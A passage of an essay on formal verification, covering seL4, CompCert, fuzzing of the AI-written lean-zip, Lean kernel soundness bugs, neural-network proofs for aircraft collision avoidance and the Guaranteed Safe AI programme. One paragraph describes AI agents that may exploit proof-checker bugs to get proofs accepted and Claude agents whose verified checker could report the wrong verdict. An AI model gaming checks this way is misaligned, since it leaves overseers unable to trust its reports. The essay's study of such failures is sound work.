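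Nobody was hurt, so these cases do not appear in Waymo's crash statistics, and more of them would not have made those statistics worse. The school district found the cases because its buses carry cameras that record passing cars.

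## Programs proved correct, from seL4 to lean-zip

However many school buses Waymo simulated, it would test only some of the ways a bus can stop in traffic. A formal proof covers every input, but it establishes only the property that someone wrote down. Researchers have proved an operating-system kernel, a compiler and a compression program correct. Other people have since tested the compiler and the compression program intensively, and their results give us a good idea of the faults that can remain after a proof.

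### Specifying a sort

Suppose a function should sort a list of numbers. An obvious specification is that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. But a function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has no numbers out of order. A proof checker would accept a proof that this function is correct by that specification.

Repairing the specification takes a few attempts:

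| The output must | A wrong function that still passes | Its output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Be in order | Return an empty list | An empty list |
| Be in order and as long as the input | Return only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Be in order and contain the same values as the input | Drop repeated numbers | 1, 3 |
| Be in order and contain each value as often as the input does | None | Only 1, 3, 3 passes |

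Insertion sort is one function that meets the repaired specification. It sets the first number, x, aside and sorts the rest the same way. It then puts x back just before the earliest number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none.

The proof that this function is correct starts with the step that puts x back. Everything before x is smaller than x and everything after it is at least as large, so the list stays in order. The list also gains exactly one x and loses nothing. If the function correctly sorts every list of n numbers, it also correctly sorts every list of n + 1, because it sorts all but the first number and then puts the first one back. An empty list needs no sorting, so the function works for lists of length 0, and therefore of length 1, 2 and so on.

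People write such arguments in a proof assistant like Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). A relatively small program inside it, the proof checker, confirms that each step follows from the previous ones.

Even the repaired specification sets no limit on running time. Given a million numbers in descending order, insertion sort makes about 500 billion comparisons, which would take over eight minutes at a billion a second. A flight computer that needed the answer in a tenth of a second would fail even though its sorting program had been proved correct.

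### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs compute, rather than how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. People sometimes object that computer science has shown program proof to be impossible, and they usually have this theorem in mind.

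For example, suppose an algorithm could determine whether any given program sorts correctly. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then sorts its input by insertion sort. The new program sorts correctly only if P eventually finishes. The algorithm could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

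Rice's theorem rules out a universal tool that always answers and is always right, so practical tools may give false alarms, fail to reach an answer, or need a person to supply the difficult steps. The theorem doesn't affect the proof about insertion sort, which needed an argument for only one program.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a tool could check them all, but the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components (Donaldson, 2026, *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*). A system of 64 parts with two states each has 2⁶⁴ states, as many as the averaging function had inputs.

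### An operating-system kernel and a compiler

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the machine. In 2009 its developers completed a proof in Isabelle that the C code refines its specification, meaning that the specification allows everything the code can do. This rules out buffer overflows and many other crashes, because the specification doesn't allow them.

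The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the refinement proofs ran to about 165,000 lines. The team estimated that the proofs took about 20 person-years, including building the necessary tools, compared with about two for designing and writing the kernel. Donaldson reports that when the team added one feature, redoing the proof took about a person-year. The proof assumed that the C compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code, the cache management and the hardware all worked correctly. Later work extended it to the compiled program on some processors, so for those versions it no longer assumes that the compiler is correct.

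A C program that has been proved correct can still misbehave if the compiler has a bug, because the machine runs the compiler's translation of the program. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the translation behaves as the original program does. According to Donaldson, its Coq development has about 6,000 lines for the compiler, 4,000 to define the meanings of the languages involved, and 32,000 for the proof.

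In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah described testing C compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. As in N-version programming, a compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested mistranslated some valid program.

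They also found errors in CompCert, but only in parts that its proof did not cover, such as the part that first reads the C program. After about six years of processor time, they had found none in its proved optimisation steps. This is strong evidence for proof because the same test had found optimisation bugs in the other compilers, so it would probably have found some in CompCert if there had been many.

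### Fuzzing lean-zip

Many programs use zlib, a C library that compresses data. In early 2026 an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean had Claude convert zlib to Lean with little human guidance. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reported in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that the new version, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved that for any data smaller than a gigabyte, at any compression level, compressing the data and decompressing the result gives back the original. People had already done similar work by hand. Senjak (2018), for example, wrote a compression program for the same format in Coq and proved that decompressing its output gives back the original data.

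The theorem is useful but weaker than it sounds. It would still hold if both functions returned their input unchanged and compressed nothing. Tests provide part of the evidence that lean-zip works with real compressed files. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, whereas an attacker would send a file made some other way.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an April test of lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on masses of automatically generated inputs. Claude ran the tests, but the researcher first removed the theorems and documentation in case Claude would give up if it knew the code had been proved correct. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the program 105,823,818 times, using tools that detect memory errors. They found no buffer overflows, out-of-bounds reads or uses of released memory in lean-zip's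 own code. But four inputs crashed the program, and these revealed two faults.

One fault was in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose contents were recorded as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and stop. The ordinary unzip program makes this comparison first.

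The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. When a program requests n bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records and stores the total as a 64-bit number. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the total rolls over to 23, as the averaging function's sum rolled over to zero. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes, reads the file into them and may overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Every version of Lean at the time had this fault. A 156-byte archive could trigger it through the same unchecked size, so proving that the archive reader rejected impossible sizes would have protected lean-zip from both faults.

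The absence of memory errors in the proved code is good evidence, but the theorem is not the only reason for it. The theorem does not cover corrupt files, which fuzzers produce in large numbers. In its own assessment of the code, Claude credited Lean's type system, which prevents many memory errors even without a proof. The tools also checked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so the 105 million runs are much weaker evidence that the decompressed data were correct.

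### False proofs that Lean accepted

The runtime and the proof checker both belong to the trusted base, which a proof assumes is correct. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI help, that the Collatz conjecture is false. Lean accepted the proof even though it was wrong. The conjecture, which is still open, says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd.

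The bug affected definitions of one data type that contained another. Lean's proof checker built a simplified version of such a definition and never checked the parts that the simplification dropped. A program could hide an invalid expression in those parts and use it to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. According to extracts from de Moura's post-mortem, which skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, his team submitted a repair within an hour of receiving a minimal example. Lean now checks the dropped parts, and the release notes of Lean (2026) date the corrected version to 28 July, three days after Kumar's proof appeared.

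This bug is only a weak reason to doubt existing proofs, because to exploit it a program had to bypass Lean's ordinary input checks and send a malformed definition straight to the proof checker. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, advised organisations that use Lean for critical security work to recheck their proofs with the corrected version, which is much easier than rewriting them.

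An older version of a second proof checker, nanoda, also accepted the false proof. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda separately, in another programming language, so that people could cross-check Lean's results. It examined the part that Lean skipped, but the hidden expression exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before the report about Lean. The programs by Knight and Leveson's students failed together on random inputs, but this input was built to get past both checkers, so even programs with completely different bugs could fail together.

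People will probably find more such bugs. Six days before the repair, Lean's developers had fixed another, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a false proof that exploited a fault outside the checker, in how Lean cuts up text. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on the blog Machine Logic, pointed out that people have found similar bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

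An AI agent whose only goal is to get a proof accepted may well exploit a bug in the checker, which a mathematician who wants to prove a theorem has no reason to do. Thompson's genetic algorithm exploited the physics of a particular chip in much the same way. Agents can also fool themselves with weak tests. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes Claude agents that wrote programs to check other software's answers and proved these checkers correct. One checker passed verification, but the code that reported its result could print the wrong verdict, like Minsky's square-root program, which calculated R and printed V. The agents' own checks missed this, but independent review and testing caught it.

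### Proofs that nobody reads

People argued about whether to trust program proofs long before AI could write them. Rosenberg took her distrust of unread proofs from *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979). The paper gives examples of false proofs that mathematicians had believed, including one of the four-colour theorem that was accepted for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis did not expect anyone to find such a flaw in a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program.

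They also doubted that anyone would verify a working system, because real programs are full of patches and keep changing. No one had done it by 1979. Even if somebody built an automatic verifier, they wrote, it would never report that a large program was verified.

They were wrong about this. seL4 and CompCert are working systems, and almost nobody has read their proofs in full. Csmith found fewer bugs in the proved parts of CompCert, so people can have good reason to trust such a proof without reading it. De Millo and his co-authors had assumed that every proof would need its own readers, but thousands of proofs can share a single proof checker, which many people study, use and attack. Kumar published a false proof, someone else reduced it to a small example, and Lean's developers repaired the checker. This closely resembles the social process that De Millo and his co-authors admired in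 mathematics, applied to the checker instead of to each proof.

Some of their other objections hold up better. They wrote that requirements are informal and a program is formal, so the step between them has to be informal, and no proof can cover it. They also said that the specification of a real system is often about as large as the system. CompCert, for example, has 4,000 lines of definitions for 6,000 lines of compiler. They saw no reason why verifying a modified program should be easier than verifying the original. This was too pessimistic, since the seL4 team spent one person-year on its new feature rather than another twenty, but that was still a lot of work.

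The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in a 1988 article, *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that a proof can establish what follows from the description of a machine, but only observation can show whether a physical machine fits that description. He concluded that no mathematical proof can guarantee how a program will behave on a physical computer.

Fetzer was logically right that a proof about a model cannot guarantee how a physical machine will behave. Thompson's circuit did not behave as its logic diagram predicted, and a proof based on that diagram would have predicted its behaviour no better. But a calculation that a bridge will bear ten tonnes also relies on a model, in this case of steel, and engineers are right to rely on it. How far we can rely on a proof depends on how well its model matches the machine, and researchers have improved the match a great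 deal since 1988.

The best example is the proof of xv6, a small operating-system kernel used for teaching, in Kaashoek and Zeldovich's *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). The proof is about the bytes of the compiled program, so it need not assume that the compiler or any other build tool works correctly. It uses a detailed model of RISC-V processors, with interrupts, power failures and several cores running at once. The model allows processors to reorder reads from memory but not writes, so the theorem would not cover a chip that reordered writes. The researchers also found a bug in the RISC-V organisation's own description of the processor, on which the model relies. Fetzer's argument doesn't imply that there are many such errors, but it does explain why more proofs would not eliminate the need to test real machines.

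### Proof at AI prices

The xv6 proof is also the best evidence so far that AI can make proof practical. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, not many fewer than seL4, and its designers did not write it with verification in mind. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude to write about 1.6 million lines of proof in 102 days, including the time they spent developing their method. They found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed it.

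If each of the two authors worked on all 102 days, they spent about one person-year, compared with about 20 for seL4. The comparison is rough because the two proofs establish different things, and the seL4 team had to invent tools and techniques that later researchers could learn from. The authors also designed the overall approach, took a large part in writing the intermediate specifications, and gave the AI agents instructions about three times as long as their paper.

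Other projects report similar savings of time. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a 7,800-line proof about one step of a compiler in about 96 hours. Experts had needed several months to prove a closely related step, but Claude used their proof as a template, so the new proof relied partly on their work. A talk on the Lean website describes a 39,000-line proof about a programming language that took 27 working days with Claude's help, compared with an estimated five or six months without it. The estimate presumably came from the person who did the work, and nobody tested it by repeating the project without Claude.

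These savings are large enough to change which programs are worth proving, but the programs are still small:

| System | Lines of program | Lines of proof | Lines of proof per line of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 6,000 | 32,000 | 5 |
| seL4 | 8,700 | 165,000 | 19 |
| xv6 | 6,657 | 1.6 million | 240 |

(The xv6 proof is so long partly because it goes down to individual steps within each instruction.)

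Bun had about 80 times as many lines as xv6. At the same ratio of proof to code, Bun would need about 129 million lines of proof, which would take 22 years to write at the same speed. More agents could share the work, but a larger program may also need more proof per line. Donaldson cites a study that found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. Dividing a program into modules with small, stable interfaces would help, as Parnas suggested, but members of the seL4 team reported that proof interfaces are rarely small or stable.

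AI may make proofs much easier to update. Donaldson thinks it is good at repairing a proof after somebody changes the program, which would weaken De Millo and his co-authors' objection about maintenance. But the evidence is mixed. *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026) compared two ways for coding agents to build reliable compiler optimisations. In one, the agents proved an optimisation correct for every program. In the other, the compiler justified each translation as it made it. The general proofs took much longer to develop, and changing an optimisation could again require substantial proof work.

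For most large systems, it makes more sense to prove correct a small part that limits the damage the rest can do. For example, an xv6 user can run an unproved program in a sandbox. The program can print anything on the screen, but the theorem guarantees that it cannot corrupt the kernel, and it can modify only files that were already open when it started. Engineers can rely on this limit without understanding the program. Such limits help little, though, when the program itself must make the dangerous decision, such as deciding when to brake a car.

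### Who checks the specification?

Somebody still has to read the theorem to see what has been proved. The main xv6 theorem specifies what may appear on the console. If the user types a command to print "hello world", the system may print those words or one of a few error messages. But the theorem does not require any output, so a kernel that printed nothing would satisfy it, like the sorting function that returned an empty list. Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge this limitation and point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it does print the words. They also have not proved that one program cannot read another's secrets.

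The two researchers understood their theorem well enough to list its gaps, but a programmer who asks an AI for a proved program may not understand what has been proved. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites research that found that specifications accepted by Dafny's verifier often had the wrong meaning. If the same AI writes the specification, the program and the proof, one misunderstanding can appear in all three, and the proof checker won't detect it.

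One remedy is to test the specification. The first version of the sorting specification would accept an empty output for the input 3, 1, 3, so a single test could reveal the gap. *AfterVibe* reports that running specifications on examples caught errors that an AI reviewer missed. Such tests can still miss mistakes, but a short specification is usually easier to test well than the program it describes.

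Another remedy, which de Moura recommends, is to use a slow, simple program as the specification for a fast, complicated one. Insertion sort could serve as the specification for a much faster sort, and the proof would show that the two programs always give the same answer. This works when people can see that the simple program is right, but nobody has an obviously correct program for deciding when a car should brake.

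Outsiders can check a specification against a program that people already rely on, if one exists. *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes a public contest, set up by the investment firm Paradigm, to find differences between the firm's formal description of the programming language Solidity and the real compiler. Contestants score points by submitting examples, which the firm's system runs automatically. The contest gives people a reason to examine a specification they would otherwise never read.

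None of these methods can find a requirement that nobody thought of. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, distinguishes a specification, which describes a machine, from a requirement, which describes what people need. In her example, an engineer in semiconductor manufacturing changed some data that his component collected for its own use. Other teams complained, because they had come to depend on the data without telling him. Even if he had proved that the new version met its specification, the other teams' work would still have gone wrong. Engineers can find such requirements only by talking to users and watching how they use the system.

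The specification is clearest when the task is already mathematical. Donaldson and his collaborators are starting to verify fast software that runs large language models for many users at once. The trained model defines exactly how to calculate each next word, or the probabilities from which to choose it, so they can try to prove that the software does the same calculation. Such a proof would rule out many mistakes in the software, but it would not show whether the model's answers are true.

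## Proofs about a neural network for aircraft collision avoidance

People wrote the kernels and compilers that researchers have proved correct, so the researchers could use what they knew about the purpose of each part. They lack this knowledge for a trained neural network, because it was produced by search. They can still prove properties of small networks. The most studied of these are networks that advise unmanned aircraft when to turn.

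### Replacing a table with 45 networks

Large airliners carry a device that warns pilots of a coming collision. Engineers have been developing a successor called ACAS X, including a version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, that gives advice about turning left or right. The engineers worked out the best advice in advance for a huge number of situations and stored it in a table of over two gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for computers approved for aircraft, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies a prototype with 45 networks, which together need less than three megabytes.

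Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (one of five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (one of nine values). Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A strong turn is three degrees a second. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 units in six layers between the inputs and outputs, and about 13,000 numbers determine what they calculate.

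Engineers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, and a bad one could lie between any two that they tried. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote down ten properties to prove. One is that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards this one, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". A solver needs this as bounds:

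| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the other aircraft | Within 3.4° of straight ahead |
| Difference between the headings | 177.6° to 180° |
| Own speed | At least 980 feet per second |
| Other aircraft's speed | At least 960 feet per second |

For every input in these ranges, some other advice must have a lower score than "clear of conflict".

### A network of two units

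Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, then adds up the products and a constant. If the result is positive, the unit passes it on, and otherwise it outputs zero. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and write ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Once we know which units are on (passing on their result) and which are off, the whole network reduces to a linear formula.

For example, suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 2, and two units:

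h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂

We want to prove that the output y never exceeds 1. The quickest method is to bound each unit separately. Since h₁ is between 0 and 2 and h₂ is between 0 and 1, y must be between −2 and 2. These bounds are correct, but the upper bound is too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1, because it combines the largest h₁, which requires x = 2, with the smallest h₂, which requires x to be at most 1.

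Splitting into cases gives the exact answer:

| h₁ | h₂ | Possible x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −1 to 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x |
| On | On | 1 to 2 | x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x |
| Off | On | None | None |

In every possible case y is at most 1, so the property holds for all infinitely many inputs. If we had claimed that y is always below 0.9, the second case would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 1.

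A third unit could be on or off in each of these four cases, making eight. With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete by building networks that encode logic puzzles. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A method that was fast for every network would therefore quickly solve a large class of puzzles for which nobody knows a fast method.

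Solvers can usually avoid most of the cases by using better bounds. In the example, h₁ is never above the line (2/3)(x + 1), and h₂ is never below (x − 1)/3. Substituting these gives y ≤ 4/3 without splitting, which is better than 2. Splitting only on h₂ then finishes the proof in two cases. If h₂ is on, y is 2 − x, which is at most 1 because x is at least 1. If h₂ is off, y equals h₁, which is at most 1 because x is at most 1.

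Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates the property. It uses the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, and lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule while it repairs them one at a time. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no input violates the property. The researchers often found that after the program had split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds settled the rest.

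### From days to seconds

Reluplex proved the property about an aircraft directly ahead for all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues checked it on, in just under eight hours in total and with about 1,240 splits per network. Proving another property for 41 networks took 4.6 days, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four.

Some of the properties were false. In one network, Reluplex found an input for which the advice disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Another property was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed for 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the researchers reported that this was acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice. They may be right, but their response shows that a counterexample can be a reason to give up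 the property instead of fixing the network.

Verification has become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reported on 13 tools that attempted thousands of problems on rented cloud computers. The 186 ACAS Xu problems had a time limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all of them, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. They proved 139 properties and refuted 47. One of these tools, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 problems. Some of the speedup comes from graphics processors, but the methods have also improved. The most successful tools use linear bounds like those in the example above and split when the bounds are too loose.

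The winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Its results on four sets of problems were:

| Network | Numbers that define it | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 905,000 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

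So a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove things about it. The VGG-16 problems were only about whether small changes to a particular picture could change the answer, and in some, only one pixel changed. The transformers are tiny versions of a modern design, but their arithmetic is harder to bound. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result should be treated with caution. The people who chose the problems had removed most cases with counterexamples, so false proofs would be hard to notice, and the organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other problems. No tool proved any of the traffic sign properties.

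Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this may make them less accurate. The competition included networks trained this way to sort small photographs into ten categories. One of them classified 57 percent of the test pictures correctly. The verifier could prove for only 35 percent of the test pictures that the network's answer would stay correct if every pixel could change by up to 8 levels out of 255.

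### Rounding and wrong answers

A verifier usually treats numbers as exact, but the computer running the network rounds them. Suppose a unit calculates ReLU(x + 100,000,000 − 100,000,000). When x is 1, the exact output is 1. But 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are eight apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 changes nothing and the unit outputs 0. A proof over the real numbers would not rule out this error, just as a proof over the whole numbers does not rule out the averaging function's overflow.

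No sensible network contains such a unit, but ordinary networks add up many products, and small errors can change a close decision. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used such errors to find altered pictures that changed a trained image classifier's answer, even though a verifier had ruled out any such alteration.

The verifier may also round numbers. Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used floating point, measured the accumulated error at intervals and restarted from the original equations if it grew too large. They acknowledged that this does not guarantee correct answers. Earlier competitions for verification tools accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with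 both counted as right. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to obey the limits exactly. They still gave a tool full marks for a counterexample if the network's output came within 0.0001 of violating the property, but they did not penalise other tools for claiming a proof when the counterexample was only a near miss of this kind.

Verifiers have ordinary bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools received penalties for wrong answers or for missing or invalid counterexamples, and the winner received one. Some of the test networks encode logic puzzles with known solutions, and a deliberately simple tool got 14 of those wrong. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no penalties in the main track. Its authors built it in two months with Claude Code, so AI can evidently produce a very good verifier. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that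 users would not have to trust most of the verifier.

### Does the aircraft avoid the collision?

The network can have the property about an aircraft directly ahead and still fail to prevent a collision. Within the property's bounds, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so if they are exactly head-on, they will meet in less than a second. Even if the network advises a strong turn and its aircraft obeys at once, the aircraft will move only about 22 feet sideways in that time, which is less than the wingspan of a small Cessna.

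To prove that the aircraft avoid each other, researchers have to analyse the full loop, in which the network's advice affects where the aircraft go and their new positions become its next inputs. One method starts with a small range of positions and speeds and finds all the advice the network could give in that range. It then calculates everywhere the aircraft could be by the time of the next advice, and repeats the process until they have passed each other. The ranges tend to grow at each step, so the method may fail to prove that a safe system is safe.

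In 2019 Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, two of the Reluplex researchers, used this approach in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. They proved that networks inspired by ACAS X would prevent collisions if the aircraft's movements stayed within certain limits. When they relaxed those limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe.

Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran studied the early ACAS Xu networks in their 2022 paper *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They worked backwards from collisions to find which earlier positions could lead to them. They made assumptions that favoured the system, namely perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows the advice instantly, and another aircraft that flies in a straight line. They still found encounters in which the networks' advice led to a collision. By then researchers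 had been using proofs to check properties of these networks for five years, and most of those properties held.

Other full-loop proofs depend on how accurate the model of the physics is. The 2026 competition included a controller for a simulated drone, and two tools settled all 80 problems about its stability, proving 68. But a second small neural network, trained to approximate the real equations, computed the drone's motion, so the proofs are about that approximation.

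### Putting a proved monitor around the network

Another approach is to limit what the network can do instead of proving anything about it, as Thompson and Layzell suggested for evolved circuits. Suppose a network flies a drone towards a wall at up to 20 metres a second, and the drone can slow by 5 metres per second every second. It then needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. A monitor measures the distance to the wall ten times a second, so the drone moves at most 2 metres between measurements. If the monitor brakes whenever the wall is within 42 metres, the drone will always have room to stop. This proof is short and remains valid even if a worse network replaces the original.

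This works because braking is always safe and the monitor needs only one distance. A collision monitor for aircraft is much harder to design, because an aircraft cannot stop in the air and the other aircraft may turn as well. Katz and colleagues mention earlier work that looked for situations in which the original ACAS X advice could not lead to a collision, and a monitor could use a map of those situations. In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the networks handle most situations and a safety net keeps the parts of the original table where the networks might be wrong.

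A monitor that makes a car brake for pedestrians would also need their locations as input, and in most driverless cars those come from another neural network.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Nobody can state "the network recognises every pedestrian" as bounds on pixels, because no formula defines the set of pictures that contain a pedestrian. Researchers usually prove something much narrower, that the network's answer for one correctly classified picture will not change if each pixel changes slightly. Such a proof is useful against an attacker who alters pictures imperceptibly, but it does not cover the same pedestrian after one step to the left, because that step changes many pixels by a large amount.

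Language raises the same difficulty. One set of competition problems uses small networks that classify sentences, for example to detect when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human. Its designers generated many rewordings of each sentence and converted them to lists of 30 numbers. They asked whether the network gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains those lists. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662. A counterexample may not correspond to any sentence, and a proof does not cover a new rewording if it falls outside the box.

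Some researchers replace the camera with a generator, a network that draws a picture from a few numbers. In one set of problems, a generator draws the view from a taxiing aircraft, given its position and heading, and a controller uses the picture to steer. The combined network has only four inputs, so researchers can bound them in meaningful units. Several tools solved all 60 problems. The proofs cover every picture the generator can draw, but the real runway may have puddles or shadows that the generator never draws.

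Even the ACAS Xu properties don't fully match their descriptions in words. One is described as covering an aircraft that is "near and approaching from the left", but its bounds include only headings within 0.3° of directly opposite, which excludes most aircraft approaching from the left.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs of this kind for much more powerful AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Clark Barrett of the Reluplex team, proposed a general framework. They argued that AI may soon be at least as critical to safety as today's infrastructure, and that developers should have to show their systems are safe above some level of risk or capability.

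The framework has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it fails to, and both hold only if the world model is right. For collision avoidance, the world model would describe how both aircraft can move, and the specification would set a minimum distance between them.

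Critics mostly attack the world model. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson made an objection like Fetzer's, and added that the threats people fear most involve systems too complicated to model in enough detail. Supporters reply that a world model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of being exact, and that a monitor can hand control to a simple backup when events contradict the model. This is a good answer for a power station or an aircraft, where engineers know roughly what can happen. But a wider range makes safety harder to prove, as Julian and Kochenderfer found when they relaxed their limits on how aircraft move. For an AI that talks to millions of people, an accurate model may have to allow for so many possibilities that nothing useful can be proved with it.

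Writing the specification is at least as hard, since nobody has a formula for harm. Supporters suggest starting with narrow tasks that have measurable limits, such as keeping the voltage in a power grid within range. This would make AI useful for those tasks, but it would not make a general-purpose assistant safe.

Another objection is that the largest AI models have thousands of times as many numbers as VGG-16, and researchers can prove only narrow properties even of VGG-16. Supporters have a better reply to this objection, which is that they don't need to verify the model if they can verify what it produces. An AI could design a small controller for the power grid and prove that the controller is safe, and engineers would only have to trust the proof checker, the world model and the specification. AI-written proofs about xv6 and other programs make this quite plausible. This approach doesn't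 help when the AI produces advice or conversation, which has nothing precise to check.

In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds speculative research, has been trying to apply the framework. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that includes a language for writing world models and specifications and a platform for checking proofs. ARIA also planned a competition to choose one team to do the machine-learning research, for which DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million. In November, ARIA (2025) explained that it had cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed because Dalrymple, who directed the programme, thought they would probably choose nobody and expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway.

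Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, she describes the programme's original aim as showing that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in business- and safety-critical fields. The programme is now moving towards applications, and ARIA expects the first to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA says it is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are correct, including code on millions of Android devices. A further call had a deadline of 31 October 2026, although ARIA expected to fund only a few proposals.

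Software and chips are a sensible place to start because people designed them and can describe them almost completely. For the same reason, success with them would be weak evidence that anyone can model a city or an epidemic well enough to prove an AI safe in it. One aim of the new projects is to contain AI agents, much as the xv6 sandbox contains an unproved program.

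## Testing large AI models and agents

ARIA hopes that AI will help to prove ordinary software correct, but researchers can prove very little about the large AI models that would do this work. These models are far bigger than the collision-avoidance networks, and people use them for almost anything they can put into words. As with Thompson's circuit, a search produced them, so nobody can say what each part is for. Many now work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. People have to rely mainly on testing to gain confidence in these models, but testing them is much harder than testing reactor software.

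### Failure rates for language models

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies the traditional theory of software reliability to these models. Let p(x) be how often input x occurs in use, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. The probability of failure on the next input is then

Σ p(x) f(x),

added up over all possible inputs. Engineers testing a reactor's protection system have a specification that tells them f, and they know roughly which emergencies the system must handle, which gives them p. For a general-purpose language model, nobody has either.

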